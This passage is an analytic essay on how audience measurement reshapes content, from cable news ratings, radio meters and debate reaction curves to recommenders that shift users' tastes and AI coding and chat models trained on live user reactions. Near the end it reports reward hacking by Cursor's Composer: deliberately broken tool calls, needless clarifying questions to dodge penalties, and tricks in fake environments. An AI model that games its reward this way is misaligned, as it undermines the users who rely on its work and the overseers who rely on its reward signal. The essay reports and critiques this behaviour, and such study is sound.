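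### Effects on voters and politicians

Noy and Rao tested whether cable news changed national priorities or producers merely gave people more of what they already cared about. They borrowed a method from Martin and Yurukoglu (2017). People flipping through channels are more likely to stop at a low number, and Fox News might be channel 30 in one town and 60 in another because of choices by local cable companies that had little to do with local politics. Satellite subscribers in the same towns provided a check. They all had one national line-up, and the local cable number didn't predict how much Fox they watched.

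Noy and Rao estimated how much extra viewing a low channel number produced. They then tested whether priorities differed in places with more of that extra viewing, after adjusting for demographics, income, unemployment and other local factors. They measured voters' priorities with Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, and politicians' priorities with campaign advertisements. Both shifted toward cultural issues where the channel number had led people to watch more cable news. They also calculated what 2022 would have looked like without Fox News, MSNBC or both.

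| Cultural share minus economic share, in percentage points | 2000 | 2022 | 2022 without Fox | 2022 without MSNBC | 2022 without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that voters named as most important | −29 | −20 | −28 | −22 | −29 |
| Subjects of campaign advertisements | −65 | −13 | −49 | −44 | −62 |

Negative numbers mean economics was still ahead. By these figures, the two channels account for 106% of the shift among voters between 2000 and 2022, and 93% of the shift in advertisements. Taken literally, these percentages mean that the terrorist attacks of 2001, the financial crisis and social media together had almost no net effect.

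Rao gave a much lower estimate in a December 2025 podcast interview, *How media incentives stoked the culture war* (Grossmann, 2025), attributing about a third of the increase since 1996 to cable news, among both voters and politicians. The later calculation starts in 2000, which may explain some of the difference. But the estimate rose from about a third of the increase to nearly all of it in seven months, so it clearly depends on the method. The later calculation also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. A network's channel number makes people watch somewhat more or less of it, while removing the network would send its whole audience elsewhere, perhaps to another channel with similar programmes. The direction of the effect is better established than its size.

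Other economists explain the rise of cultural politics without reference to the news. Kellogg Insight's *Why Politicians Keep Campaigning on Culture* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which candidates campaign on cultural issues because voters find economic messages harder to interpret. This could explain part of the national trend, but not why advertisements became more cultural in places where Fox had a low channel number.

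### Radio before and after the meter

The change in the data is clearer in American radio. Until 2007, the ratings company Arbitron asked a sample of listeners to write down in diaries what they had heard. It then began issuing Portable People Meters, small devices that people carry and that detect which stations are audible. Philadelphia got the meters first, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new gizmo revises radio's ratings system* (2009) reports that estimates of audience size changed along with the method. A station's rating could therefore fall even if the station had lost no listeners. Some people in the industry thought the new system was flawed and possibly discriminatory.

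Diaries had shaped programmes too, according to a Los Angeles Times account quoted in ArtsJournal's *How A New Way Of Measuring Radio Ratings Has Changed Radio Programming*. Stations repeated their call letters incessantly so that diary-keepers would remember what they had listened to. They might start a contest at 7:25 to get diary credit for both the 7:15 and the 7:30 quarter-hours. The meter made these tricks pointless, and some of the programming that disappeared with them had probably annoyed listeners.

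The meter led radio stations to try new ways of raising their ratings. Media Monitors, a company that tracks broadcasts, compared the timing of commercial breaks in two successive summers. Its president told Radio World that twice as many stations in metered cities were playing commercials at a quarter past the hour as a year earlier. Stations in cities that still used diaries kept their breaks at around 20 and 50 minutes past. Arbitron credited a station with a quarter-hour if somebody listened for at least five minutes of it, and a break that straddled two quarter-hours left time for five minutes of listening in each. The difference between metered and diary cities is good evidence that the measurement changed the schedule, since it is hard to see why listeners' preferences would have changed only in metered cities.

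The evidence on talk and music is weaker. The consultant Chris Elliott says in Radio World's *PPM Transforms Radio's Clock* that stations more often played songs without talk between them. The consultancy Jacobs Media reported that listeners of some stations began changing channel as soon as a presenter spoke, and said this might lead many programmers to conclude that success meant less talk and no mistakes. Several people in the trade thought Clear Channel, then a large station owner, was already taking that approach.

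MediaPost's *How Arbitron's PPM Ratings Have Changed Radio Programming* suggests that stations also played fewer new songs because the meter shows when someone hears the first notes and leaves. This puts unfamiliar songs at a disadvantage. If listeners would have liked a song on the fourth hearing, a station that drops it after the first won't learn this from its data.

The stations that cut the most talk did not clearly get higher ratings. Edison Research (2009) listened to several stations in Philadelphia. One kept every talk break under 20 seconds and was tied for thirteenth place. WMMR, a rock station, ran a break with an interview that lasted almost five minutes, yet in the middle of the day it had more than double the audience of WYSP, a more streamlined station with similar music. These examples show that a station can lose some listeners when a presenter speaks and still have more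 listeners overall. Minute-by-minute data record those departures immediately, but people's reasons for choosing the station may have developed over years. A few stations in one city can't show that talk attracts listeners, since popular presenters may be able to talk more without driving their audience away.

Coleman Insights' *Real PPM Panelists Tell All* (2008) complained that some of the many pronouncements about how to programme for the meter rested on scant or even erroneous evidence. Some of the cuts to talk may therefore have come from consultants' theories about the meter rather than from its readings. Jacobs Media's own interviews with people aged 17 to 28 suggest that those theories overlooked boredom. Most of the interviewees were bored by music radio, and removing whatever makes listeners leave in the moment doesn't give them a reason to come back.

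### Sesame Street's second test

The makers of *Sesame Street* used similar data in the late 1960s, but they never relied on it alone. Their research director, Edward Palmer, sat a child in front of a television with a slide screen beside it. The screen showed a new picture every 7.5 seconds, and an observer noted when the child looked away from the programme. The combined records of many children gave a curve of attention, and producers reworked or dropped passages where it fell. Attention fell during early street scenes, which had only human actors, so the producers added Big Bird and Oscar the Grouch.

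A child who is looking at the slides probably isn't learning much from the programme, so it made sense to test attention first. But the researchers tested comprehension separately, by asking children about what they had seen. A funny passage that every child watched could still fail if none of them could say what it was about.

An experiment published in 1979 showed why the second test was necessary. Elizabeth Lorch, Daniel Anderson and Stephen Levin showed *Sesame Street* to 72 five-year-olds, some in a room with toys and some in a room without. The children with toys looked at the screen about 44% of the time and the others about 87%, but both groups understood the programme equally well. The children with toys apparently listened as they played and looked up when they heard something worth watching.

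Attention was still related to comprehension among the children with toys, since those who were looking when a piece of information appeared were more likely to understand it. A producer who saw that correlation would be persuaded to use attention as a proxy for learning. But when the researchers raised attention by removing the toys, comprehension didn't rise. Looking and understanding had gone together partly because children look at things they can follow. Attention would therefore have been a good proxy if a producer made a confusing passage clearer, but not if the producer added noises to draw the children's eyes back to the screen.

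With 36 children in each of two groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also tested only five-year-olds and one kind of programme. Two-year-olds may be less able to follow a story by ear, so their attention might be a better guide to what they understand.

Moonbug, the company that owns CoComelon, a series of animated songs for very young children, uses a modern version of Palmer's slide screen. *A Kid's Show Juggernaut That Leaves Nothing to Chance* (New York Times, 2022) describes how it works. The company places a small screen, which staff call the Distractatron, near the one showing its programme and plays a loop of ordinary scenes on it, such as a person pouring coffee. An observer notes when a child looks at the small screen, and the company can use those notes to make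 that part of the programme more engaging.

Moonbug defends its programmes by saying they teach young children life skills such as empathy and resilience, and in 2026 it was working with researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Distractatron measures only whether children are looking at the screen, so its data can't support that defence or the popular charge that CoComelon harms children. Either claim needs an outcome measure, such as whether children who watch an episode about sharing then share more than children who watch something else. The *Sesame Street* researchers used a similar instrument, but they also had a way to find out when its results were misleading.

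### Would it have happened without the data?

Some of the drift in news happened without minute-by-minute ratings. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) examines American local newspapers in the years after Fox News arrived. The newspapers had no comparable data for their printed pages, yet their content became more conservative where Fox had more viewers. The researchers consider persuasion, cost-cutting and competition as possible reasons. Broadcast news later moved towards culture as well. Noy told Grossmann that networks once ran their news divisions for prestige, even at a loss, and that pressure to make a profit had since grown.

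Competition can also affect programming through a single crude rating, without minute-by-minute data. In December 2020, the conservative channel Newsmax beat Fox for the first time, by fewer than 30,000 viewers in one audience segment at 7 p.m. on one evening. According to Confessore, this alarmed Fox's executives, and a former executive said that Rupert Murdoch, whose family controls the company, told its chief executive to clean house. Fox disputes that. In January 2021, it replaced the 7 p.m. news programme with opinion and dismissed Stirewalt, who had defended its early and correct call that Biden had won Arizona.

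Owners' influence is harder to separate from that of their markets. Martin and Yurukoglu cite research showing that owners' politics had little effect on newspapers' slant, but they note that there are too few cable news channels to run the same test. *Media Slant is Contagious* lists several later studies in which ownership influenced content or was correlated with it. At Fox, Rupert Murdoch gave Carlson his evening programme and promoted him twice within months, before the summer when the programme's new direction took shape. The Murdochs evidently wanted both the audience and the host, so their choices don't show which mattered more.

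Ownership doesn't explain everything, though. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) measured the partisanship of programmes from 2013 to 2025 and found large differences within Fox. *Hannity* was highly partisan and *Special Report with Bret Baier* relatively moderate, although they shared the same owners and market. Radio ILOVEIT reports that Denmark's public broadcaster also studies minute-by-minute listening from portable meters, so interest in such data isn't limited to companies run by the Murdochs. *Sesame Street* is the best example of a different aim leading to a different use of the data, but it is one programme, made by people who had set out to teach.

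University of Colorado Boulder's *Selling anger* (2025) reports a study in which 60% of Fox's coverage of the parties in 2024 was about Democrats, while MSNBC's showed the reverse pattern. One of the study's researchers suspects that social media made it easy for channels to experiment and discover that anger sells, but the study didn't test that. Rao told Grossmann that cable channels were the first to fit news closely to viewers' minute-by-minute behaviour, and he sees the automated ranking of social media as an extension of that process. Neither view shows what cable channels would have done with coarser data, so the contribution of the detailed data remains unclear.

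A network could find out by giving minute-by-minute ratings to the staff of randomly chosen programmes and only quarter-hour ratings to the staff of the others. Fox came fairly close to this when it used the detailed figures heavily for its evening programmes before its daytime ones. But managers chose the order, and they had already seen the evening programmes succeed by the time they changed the daytime ones.

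Cable news would probably have moved towards culture without minute-by-minute ratings, only more slowly. It was attracting entertainment viewers in the 1990s, long before Fox's evening teams expanded their use of the detailed ratings. Quarter-hour ratings are also enough to show, over several weeks, that a block on immigration holds more viewers than a block on taxes, though they can't show that viewers began to leave four minutes into the block, when the reporter came on.

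## When measuring an audience changes its opinions

Broadcasters of election debates have shown the reaction curve on screen, where it can influence viewers. During one of the 2008 American presidential debates, CNN showed the live reactions of 25 undecided voters in Columbus, Ohio, to about 9.2 million viewers, according to Southern Methodist University's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*. TV Technology's *CNN HD Brings High-Tech to Debates* reports that the network drew separate lines for Democrats, Republicans and independents in another of that year's debates. If a group of 25 is split evenly among the three, each line represents about eight people.

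### Fake curves

Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007), in *Social Influence on Political Judgments*, tested the curve's influence by showing students a fake one. In groups of 15 to 20, the students turned dials while watching excerpts from a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. The researchers told them that the line on the screen was their group's average, but had programmed it in advance to favour one candidate. Mitchell reports that students who saw the pro-Reagan curve rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those who saw the pro-Mondale curve rated it more than 20 points below, a difference of about 36 points between the groups.

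The design may have enlarged the effect. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, point out that students with dials could compare their setting with the group's, and that the debate was many years old, so nobody had a vote at stake. They ran their experiment during the final British election debate of 2010, held a week before polling day between Gordon Brown, David Cameron and Nick Clegg.

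The 150 participants, all students at Royal Holloway, University of London, watched the whole debate live in two lecture theatres. They had no dials and thought the experiment was about memory. In his office, Davis used a keyboard to move a curve up and down so that it seemed to respond to the speakers, and software turned it into two biased versions. In the version that favoured Brown, the line rose 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply when he spoke, and did the reverse when anyone else spoke. The other version favoured Clegg in the same way.

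| Who won the debate? | Curve favoured Brown | Curve favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

Cameron won in larger polls, but he did badly in both groups, and both curves were biased against him. Only 13% of participants were sure that somebody had manipulated the curve, and the pattern was the same among those who suspected nothing. The curve also affected whom participants wanted as prime minister, even if they had named a favourite beforehand.

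The experiment's significance tests don't account for the fact that everyone who saw the pro-Clegg curve sat in one room and everyone who saw the pro-Brown curve sat in the other. If a few people in one room laughed at Brown early on, their neighbours may have followed. In other experiments, Fein and colleagues shifted judgements a lot by editing out a debate audience's response to one-liners, and by having people who worked for them react in the room. The 44-point gap in Clegg's share is probably too large for such reactions to explain entirely, but with only one room per curve, nobody can tell how much of it the curve caused.

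Davis and colleagues also say that the curve influenced voting intentions, but this claim is harder to support. They asked participants how much the debate would influence their vote, but not whom they would vote for. They also had to reveal the deception straight afterwards, so they couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

Seeing a curve may lower viewers' opinions of a performance more easily than it raises them. Weaver, Huck and Brosius showed people clips from the German version of *Pop Idol* with a positive, negative or neutral fake curve. The negative curve lowered viewers' ratings and enjoyment, but the positive curve didn't raise either compared with the neutral one. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports something similar for songs. A system's recommendations changed how much people liked the songs, and trust in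 the system strengthened the influence of its "dislike" cues.

The most detailed study is a doctoral dissertation by Barbara Wolf, who showed Germans a debate between two Austrian politicians. Mitchell reports 100 viewers, but Michaela Maier's review of *Beurteilung politischer Kandidaten in TV-Duellen* (2011) gives 330, in ten experimental conditions. Candidates who did badly on the curve got lower ratings from viewers, and the curve's effect was strongest when it was favourable and matched the viewer's existing preference. According to Mitchell, the curve changed viewers' beliefs about what others thought more than it changed their own verdicts. Wolf's viewers didn't know the politicians, and she cautioned that the results might not apply to familiar candidates.

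### The objection about students

Schill and Kirk, who had persuaded CNN to use dials, rejected the early experiments because the participants were students. They argued that students lack the interest, motivation or ability to follow the arguments, so they look to the graph for a cue. Mitchell replied that Schill and Kirk gave no evidence for this and themselves relied on studies of students to defend the accuracy of dials. He added that the later experiments by Davis and Wolf used participants from the general population.

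That last point is wrong about Davis, whose participants were all students, 95% of them aged 18 to 25. But his experiment answers the part of the objection about motivation. These students were watching live, a week before an election in which they could vote, and the curve influenced even those who had already picked a favourite. Saks, Compton and colleagues (2016) also found in *Dialed In* that on-screen curves changed students' ratings of candidates regardless of party. An experiment on older voters watching at home would be a better test. Even if only inattentive viewers follow the graph, that would not be reassuring, because many people watching at home are inattentive.

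### What broadcasters did

CNN was still showing the curve in 2012, despite the early warnings. In 2011, Davis and colleagues urged broadcasters to stop showing it during debates, noting that ITV's curve in the British debates came from only 20 undecided voters. With the 20-point spread used earlier, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so even a curve nobody had manipulated could favour a candidate by chance. The team warned in the University of Bristol's *Voters swayed by interactive 'worm' graph during election debate* (2011) that a biased curve could decide a close election if their results held for the general population.

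It is unclear whether any broadcaster dropped or restricted the curve because of this research. CNN still ran a dial group during the first presidential debate of 2020, according to Dialsmith's *CNN Dial Tests the First Presidential Debate*, but viewers may not have seen the results on screen.

CNN had a commercial reason to keep the curve. Mitchell quotes a 2008 report that the network thought dial testing had raised its debate ratings. Viewers in Wolf's study found a debate with a curve more interesting and more helpful in forming an opinion, though less demanding. A feature that made viewers' opinions less independent may therefore have raised ratings.

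### When the audience's taste changes

Content can also change what people like without showing them anyone else's reactions. Cable news seems to have changed voters' priorities this way. A higher score may then come from a change in what the audience likes rather than from better content.

Suppose a news programme can be careful or sensational. At first, viewers rate the careful version 70 out of 100 and the sensational version 60. A season of careful programmes doesn't change these ratings, but after a season of sensational ones, viewers rate the sensational version 90 and the careful version 40.

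| Version shown in both seasons | First season | Second season | Total | Total by original taste | Total by changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 70 | 140 | 140 | 80 |
| Sensational | 60 | 90 | 150 | 120 | 180 |

A producer who tests both versions today will choose the careful one, which scores 70 to the sensational version's 60. In the second season the careful version still scores 70, but the sensational version rises to 90, although the programme hasn't improved. A producer who wants the highest total over two seasons will therefore choose the sensational version, which wins by 150 to 140. Switching versions between seasons gives a lower total than keeping either one. If the second season counts *w* times as much as the first, the sensational version wins when 60 + 90*w* is greater than 70 + 70*w*, or when *w* is above one half.

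An A/B test that ran for two seasons would not reveal the change in taste. Each group would rate the version it had been watching, and the sensational version would win by 90 to 70. To detect the change, the producer would have to show both versions to people who had seen neither. They would still prefer the careful one, by 70 to 60.

But a change in taste isn't necessarily bad. The same numbers could describe somebody who finds string quartets dull at first but, after a season of concerts, loves them and is bored by the music they used to prefer. In the news example, viewers prefer the careful version at first and the sensational one after their taste changes, and we can't tell from the scores which preference should count.

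### Systems that learn to change their audience

A producer could foresee the change in taste and plan for it, but a learning algorithm may exploit it without anyone intending that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommendation system judged on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, which it might do by changing their interests or driving away the people who are hardest to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for any change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes.

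They tested whether algorithms would pursue such changes in a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that learns only from its current reward should therefore defect every time, and the basic learning algorithm did. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of these programs cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. The selection step had favoured programs that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

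A broadcaster could make the same mistake by running several versions of a programme for months and keeping the one with the best current ratings. That would favour any version that had changed its viewers' taste, even if nobody at the company was thinking about the future.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Its users became more interested in whatever topic it put first, and used the service more or less depending on how much that topic interested them. Adding the selection step made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. Because the researchers built in the tendency for interests to shift, the simulation shows that selection can amplify such shifts, but not that real readers change in this way. The researchers also tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit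 from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Which preferences to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. Reinforcement learning normally scores every action with one fixed rule, called a reward function. In this paper, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the value that a person in state θ places on action *a*, which leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′. Since the system's actions can change θ, the designer has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

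In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who would score this at −100 now but at +100 once they had converted him. If the system serves Bob's current preferences at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores +100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third exposure onwards. Serving his later preferences is worse, because the system then ignores his original objection and converting him raises its score even if it acts only once.

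Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him from conversion, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and try to reverse any doubts he developed. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing poetry.

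The researchers compare eight rules, each of which can either encourage harmful influence or leave the system doing too little. Under one rule, the system considers only the next reward. This removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which pleases users at first but eventually loses their trust. Another rule uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, so the system gets no credit for improving them, as a good teacher might. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

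An invented example can prove that a rule sometimes fails, but not that it usually does. If a product barely affects its users' tastes, as a spelling checker does, it matters little whether it serves their earlier or later preferences. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people generally manage to help others whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But their argument does show that measuring preferences more accurately wouldn't solve the problem, because they assume the designer already knows all of them.

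### Tests on people

In Shi, Fang and colleagues' *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that such choices are path-dependent and progressively lead people away from human connection.

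But the reported group sizes imply that about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the human group had initially chosen AI. The chatbot group's preferences barely changed overall. Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. The experiment is still good evidence that five minutes can change a preference.

Shi and colleagues found better evidence of a shift towards AI in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences moved away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study did not test whether a chatbot trained on these users' reactions would learn to encourage that shift.

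People's general views about AI may be more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. But they could see their old answers, which makes it easy to agree. Someone can also keep wanting an honest assistant while changing their mind about which answers are honest.

A lasting rise in a score can also come from a change in the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommendation algorithm, which had learned from what users did during the campaign. The users' tastes may have stayed the same while the algorithm got better at serving them.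 A platform could separate the two explanations by keeping the old algorithm for a random group of users during and after a campaign. If their engagement also rose and stayed high, the algorithm's learning could not be the whole explanation.

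## How AI systems are trained on live reactions

A company that trains an AI system on its users' reactions has to choose which reactions to count. Users give star ratings deliberately, while clicks and long conversations are by-products of using the service, and a change in someone's voice may be involuntary. Deliberate reactions are the easiest to interpret, but companies get few of them. Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, asks users to rate only 5% of responses, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). But Chai can measure the length of every conversation and record when users press a button to get a different reply.

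*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists five reactions that Meta tried to learn from when training the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies side by side and ranked them by how engaging they were. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements.

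Programming tools offer a stronger signal, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code. Cognition, which makes coding agents, also looked at how long people in its in-house trials took to switch away from an early bug-checking tool, and used such data to adjust the training reward. There is much less evidence about involuntary signals. Hume AI, a voice software company, advertises training based on vocal expression. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts brain activity, but the model is a research tool.

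| Signal, from most to least deliberate | Documented use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings, thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Commercial, to select replies or training examples | Irvine and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| Side-by-side choices | Commercial, with trained annotators at Meta | Nie and colleagues |
| Suggestions accepted or rejected | Commercial, as a direct reward | Jackson and colleagues |
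| Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups | Commercial, as reward signals and test measures | Daily Dose of Data Science; Jackson and colleagues |
| Clicks | Commercial, to train a model that scores advertisements | Jiang and colleagues |
| Conversation length | Commercial, to train a model that scores replies | Irvine and colleagues |
| Return visits | Commercial, to compare finished systems | Irvine and colleagues |
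| Tone of voice | Advertised by the seller | Hume AI |
| Facial expression | Measurement products, but no clear case of training on live users | Hume AI's *About the Science* |
| Brain signals | Research | d'Ascoli and colleagues |

An AI system is trained on live reactions when the company uses them to change the model for later conversations. A voice assistant that detects frustration and softens its next sentence is only adapting within one conversation. In September 2026, Nuance Labs raised $50 million to build a model that processes and produces conversational cues at the same time (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*). Such a model could respond to users' reactions without being trained on them.

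### From a reaction to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give, and those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Cursor adjusts Tab's weights with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model itself, treated as a rule for choosing actions. In its basic form, the update is:

new θ = θ + η × average of [*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ)]

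Here θ stands for the weights and *s* for the situation, such as the user's code and the position of the cursor. The action *a* is what the model did, and π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability of that action in that situation. The company calculates the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) from the user's reaction. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The average is over many interactions, and η sets the size of the step.

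In the simplified Tab example from earlier, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, showing it earns 0.15 on average, which is more than showing nothing earns. If the model currently shows it half the time, and a single weight controls the choice through a standard S-shaped curve, the average update is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.0375. With η set to 1, this update raises the chance of showing the suggestion from 50% to 50.9%.

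An acceptance changes the weight by +0.375 and a rejection changes it by −0.125. Because these updates differ so much, estimating their average with a standard error of 10% would take about 2,200 interactions, for just one weight and one kind of suggestion. Live training therefore suits a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

The formula also requires the actions to come from the model being updated. After one update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh data. Meta tested a related point by training the same starting model on two sets of conversations. Training on conversations with its latest model led to 10.6% more engagement among active users than training on conversations with earlier versions.

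Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to reject far fewer.

### Learned scores, direct feedback and A/B tests

Tab can use acceptance as its reward because users react to almost every suggestion. When reactions are rarer, companies often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would react to an answer. It can then score millions of answers that nobody has seen.

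Jiang and colleagues trained their reward model on old Facebook advertisements. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and target audience, so the researchers could pair two texts and mark the one with the higher click rate as preferred. The model gives each text a score, *r*. In the usual version of this method, the predicted chance that text 1 beats text 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. They also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

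They then trained the advertisement writer, AdLlama, to maximise the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL − α × length(*y*)

The advertiser's original text is *x* and the model's version is *y*. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty helps keep the model's text close to the kind the reward model can judge. The last term penalises long texts, which the model otherwise tended to produce.

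Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half used AdLlama, and the other half used a model that had only learned to imitate selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers using AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average against 16.8. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more to choose from.

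Clicks are also a proxy for purchases, as the researchers acknowledge, used because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. AdLlama learned from one batch of past reactions, not continuously from live ones. An advertiser had to select each text before the public saw it, much as a candidate could turn down a phrase from Frank Luntz.

Training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoids the reward model's mistakes. A thumbs-up might count as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, with unrated answers left out. But each user normally sees only one answer to their question, so a low rating could be due to a bad answer, a hard question or the user's bad mood. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, reports a related problem. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt, so the team couldn't use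 it with a single accept or reject. With a reward model, a company can generate eight answers to the same prompt and score them all.

An A/B test between finished models is much coarser, because it doesn't show which answers made the difference. Meta typically gave a new character model and the current one 10% of traffic each and compared them over a week. The advantage is that the test measures people's actual behaviour, so it can reveal when a model has learned to score well with the reward model but not with people.

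### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code under a programmer's direction. Each training cycle begins with billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs the new version through standard tests. If Cursor finds no significant decline in the results, it releases the new version about five hours after the cycle began.

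In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may be due to the shorter wait rather than better code. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and 80% of edits stayed before, 81.8% would stay after.

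Whether a programmer keeps an edit is closer to an outcome measure than a thumbs-up is, because programmers usually run their code. But Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. If a fault appears a month later, the edit that caused it will already have counted as a success.

Composer twice learned to raise its reward in a way Cursor hadn't intended, which is known as reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a "tool call" in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward.

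Suppose success gets a reward of +1, failure gets −1, and a broken tool call gets 0. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so the model does better by breaking the call. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, attempting the task has the higher expected reward even at a 30% chance of success.

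Composer's other hack was to ask clarifying questions. Like a broken call, a question earned a reward of zero, so the model could avoid work without being penalised. Cursor couldn't fix this by penalising every question, because some requests really are ambiguous, and it hasn't published the reward formula that stabilised the rate of editing. Tab also received zero for showing nothing, but Cursor intended that, because showing nothing is often the right choice.

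Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to get away with. They say that a model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will react badly, so each hack becomes "a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

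That last condition holds only if most of the problem is absent. The two hacks also give the argument little support. Cursor noticed the questions by monitoring the editing rate, and it doesn't say that users' complaints revealed either hack. In the first case, Cursor discarded exactly the examples in which users had reason to complain. The argument is stronger for failures that programmers notice, such as code that won't run, than for answers that please people but serve them badly.

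Developers can also catch reward hacking in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on realistic coding tasks, where the model makes several attempts at each problem and earns rewards for correct, concise code. At times the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The team watched for such habits and added new rewards when needed.

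Cursor's better argument for using real people is that it can simulate a computer much more accurately than it can simulate the person using it. Another problem with simulation is that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

As tasks get longer, Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in every few hours or less often, and to judge a complete result instead of one edit. That would bring the reward closer to what users want, but rewards would be fewer and each would cover many more decisions. Cursor added text feedback when training Composer 2.5, noting that it is increasingly hard to tell which decisions led to a reward when a session runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

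### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai's 2023 system used conversation length as a sign of quality. The developers labelled a reply "engaging" if the user sent at least a chosen number of further messages, which was one in the simplest version. They trained a small reward model on these labels and left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. The chatbot wrote several replies each time, and the system showed the user the one with the highest score.

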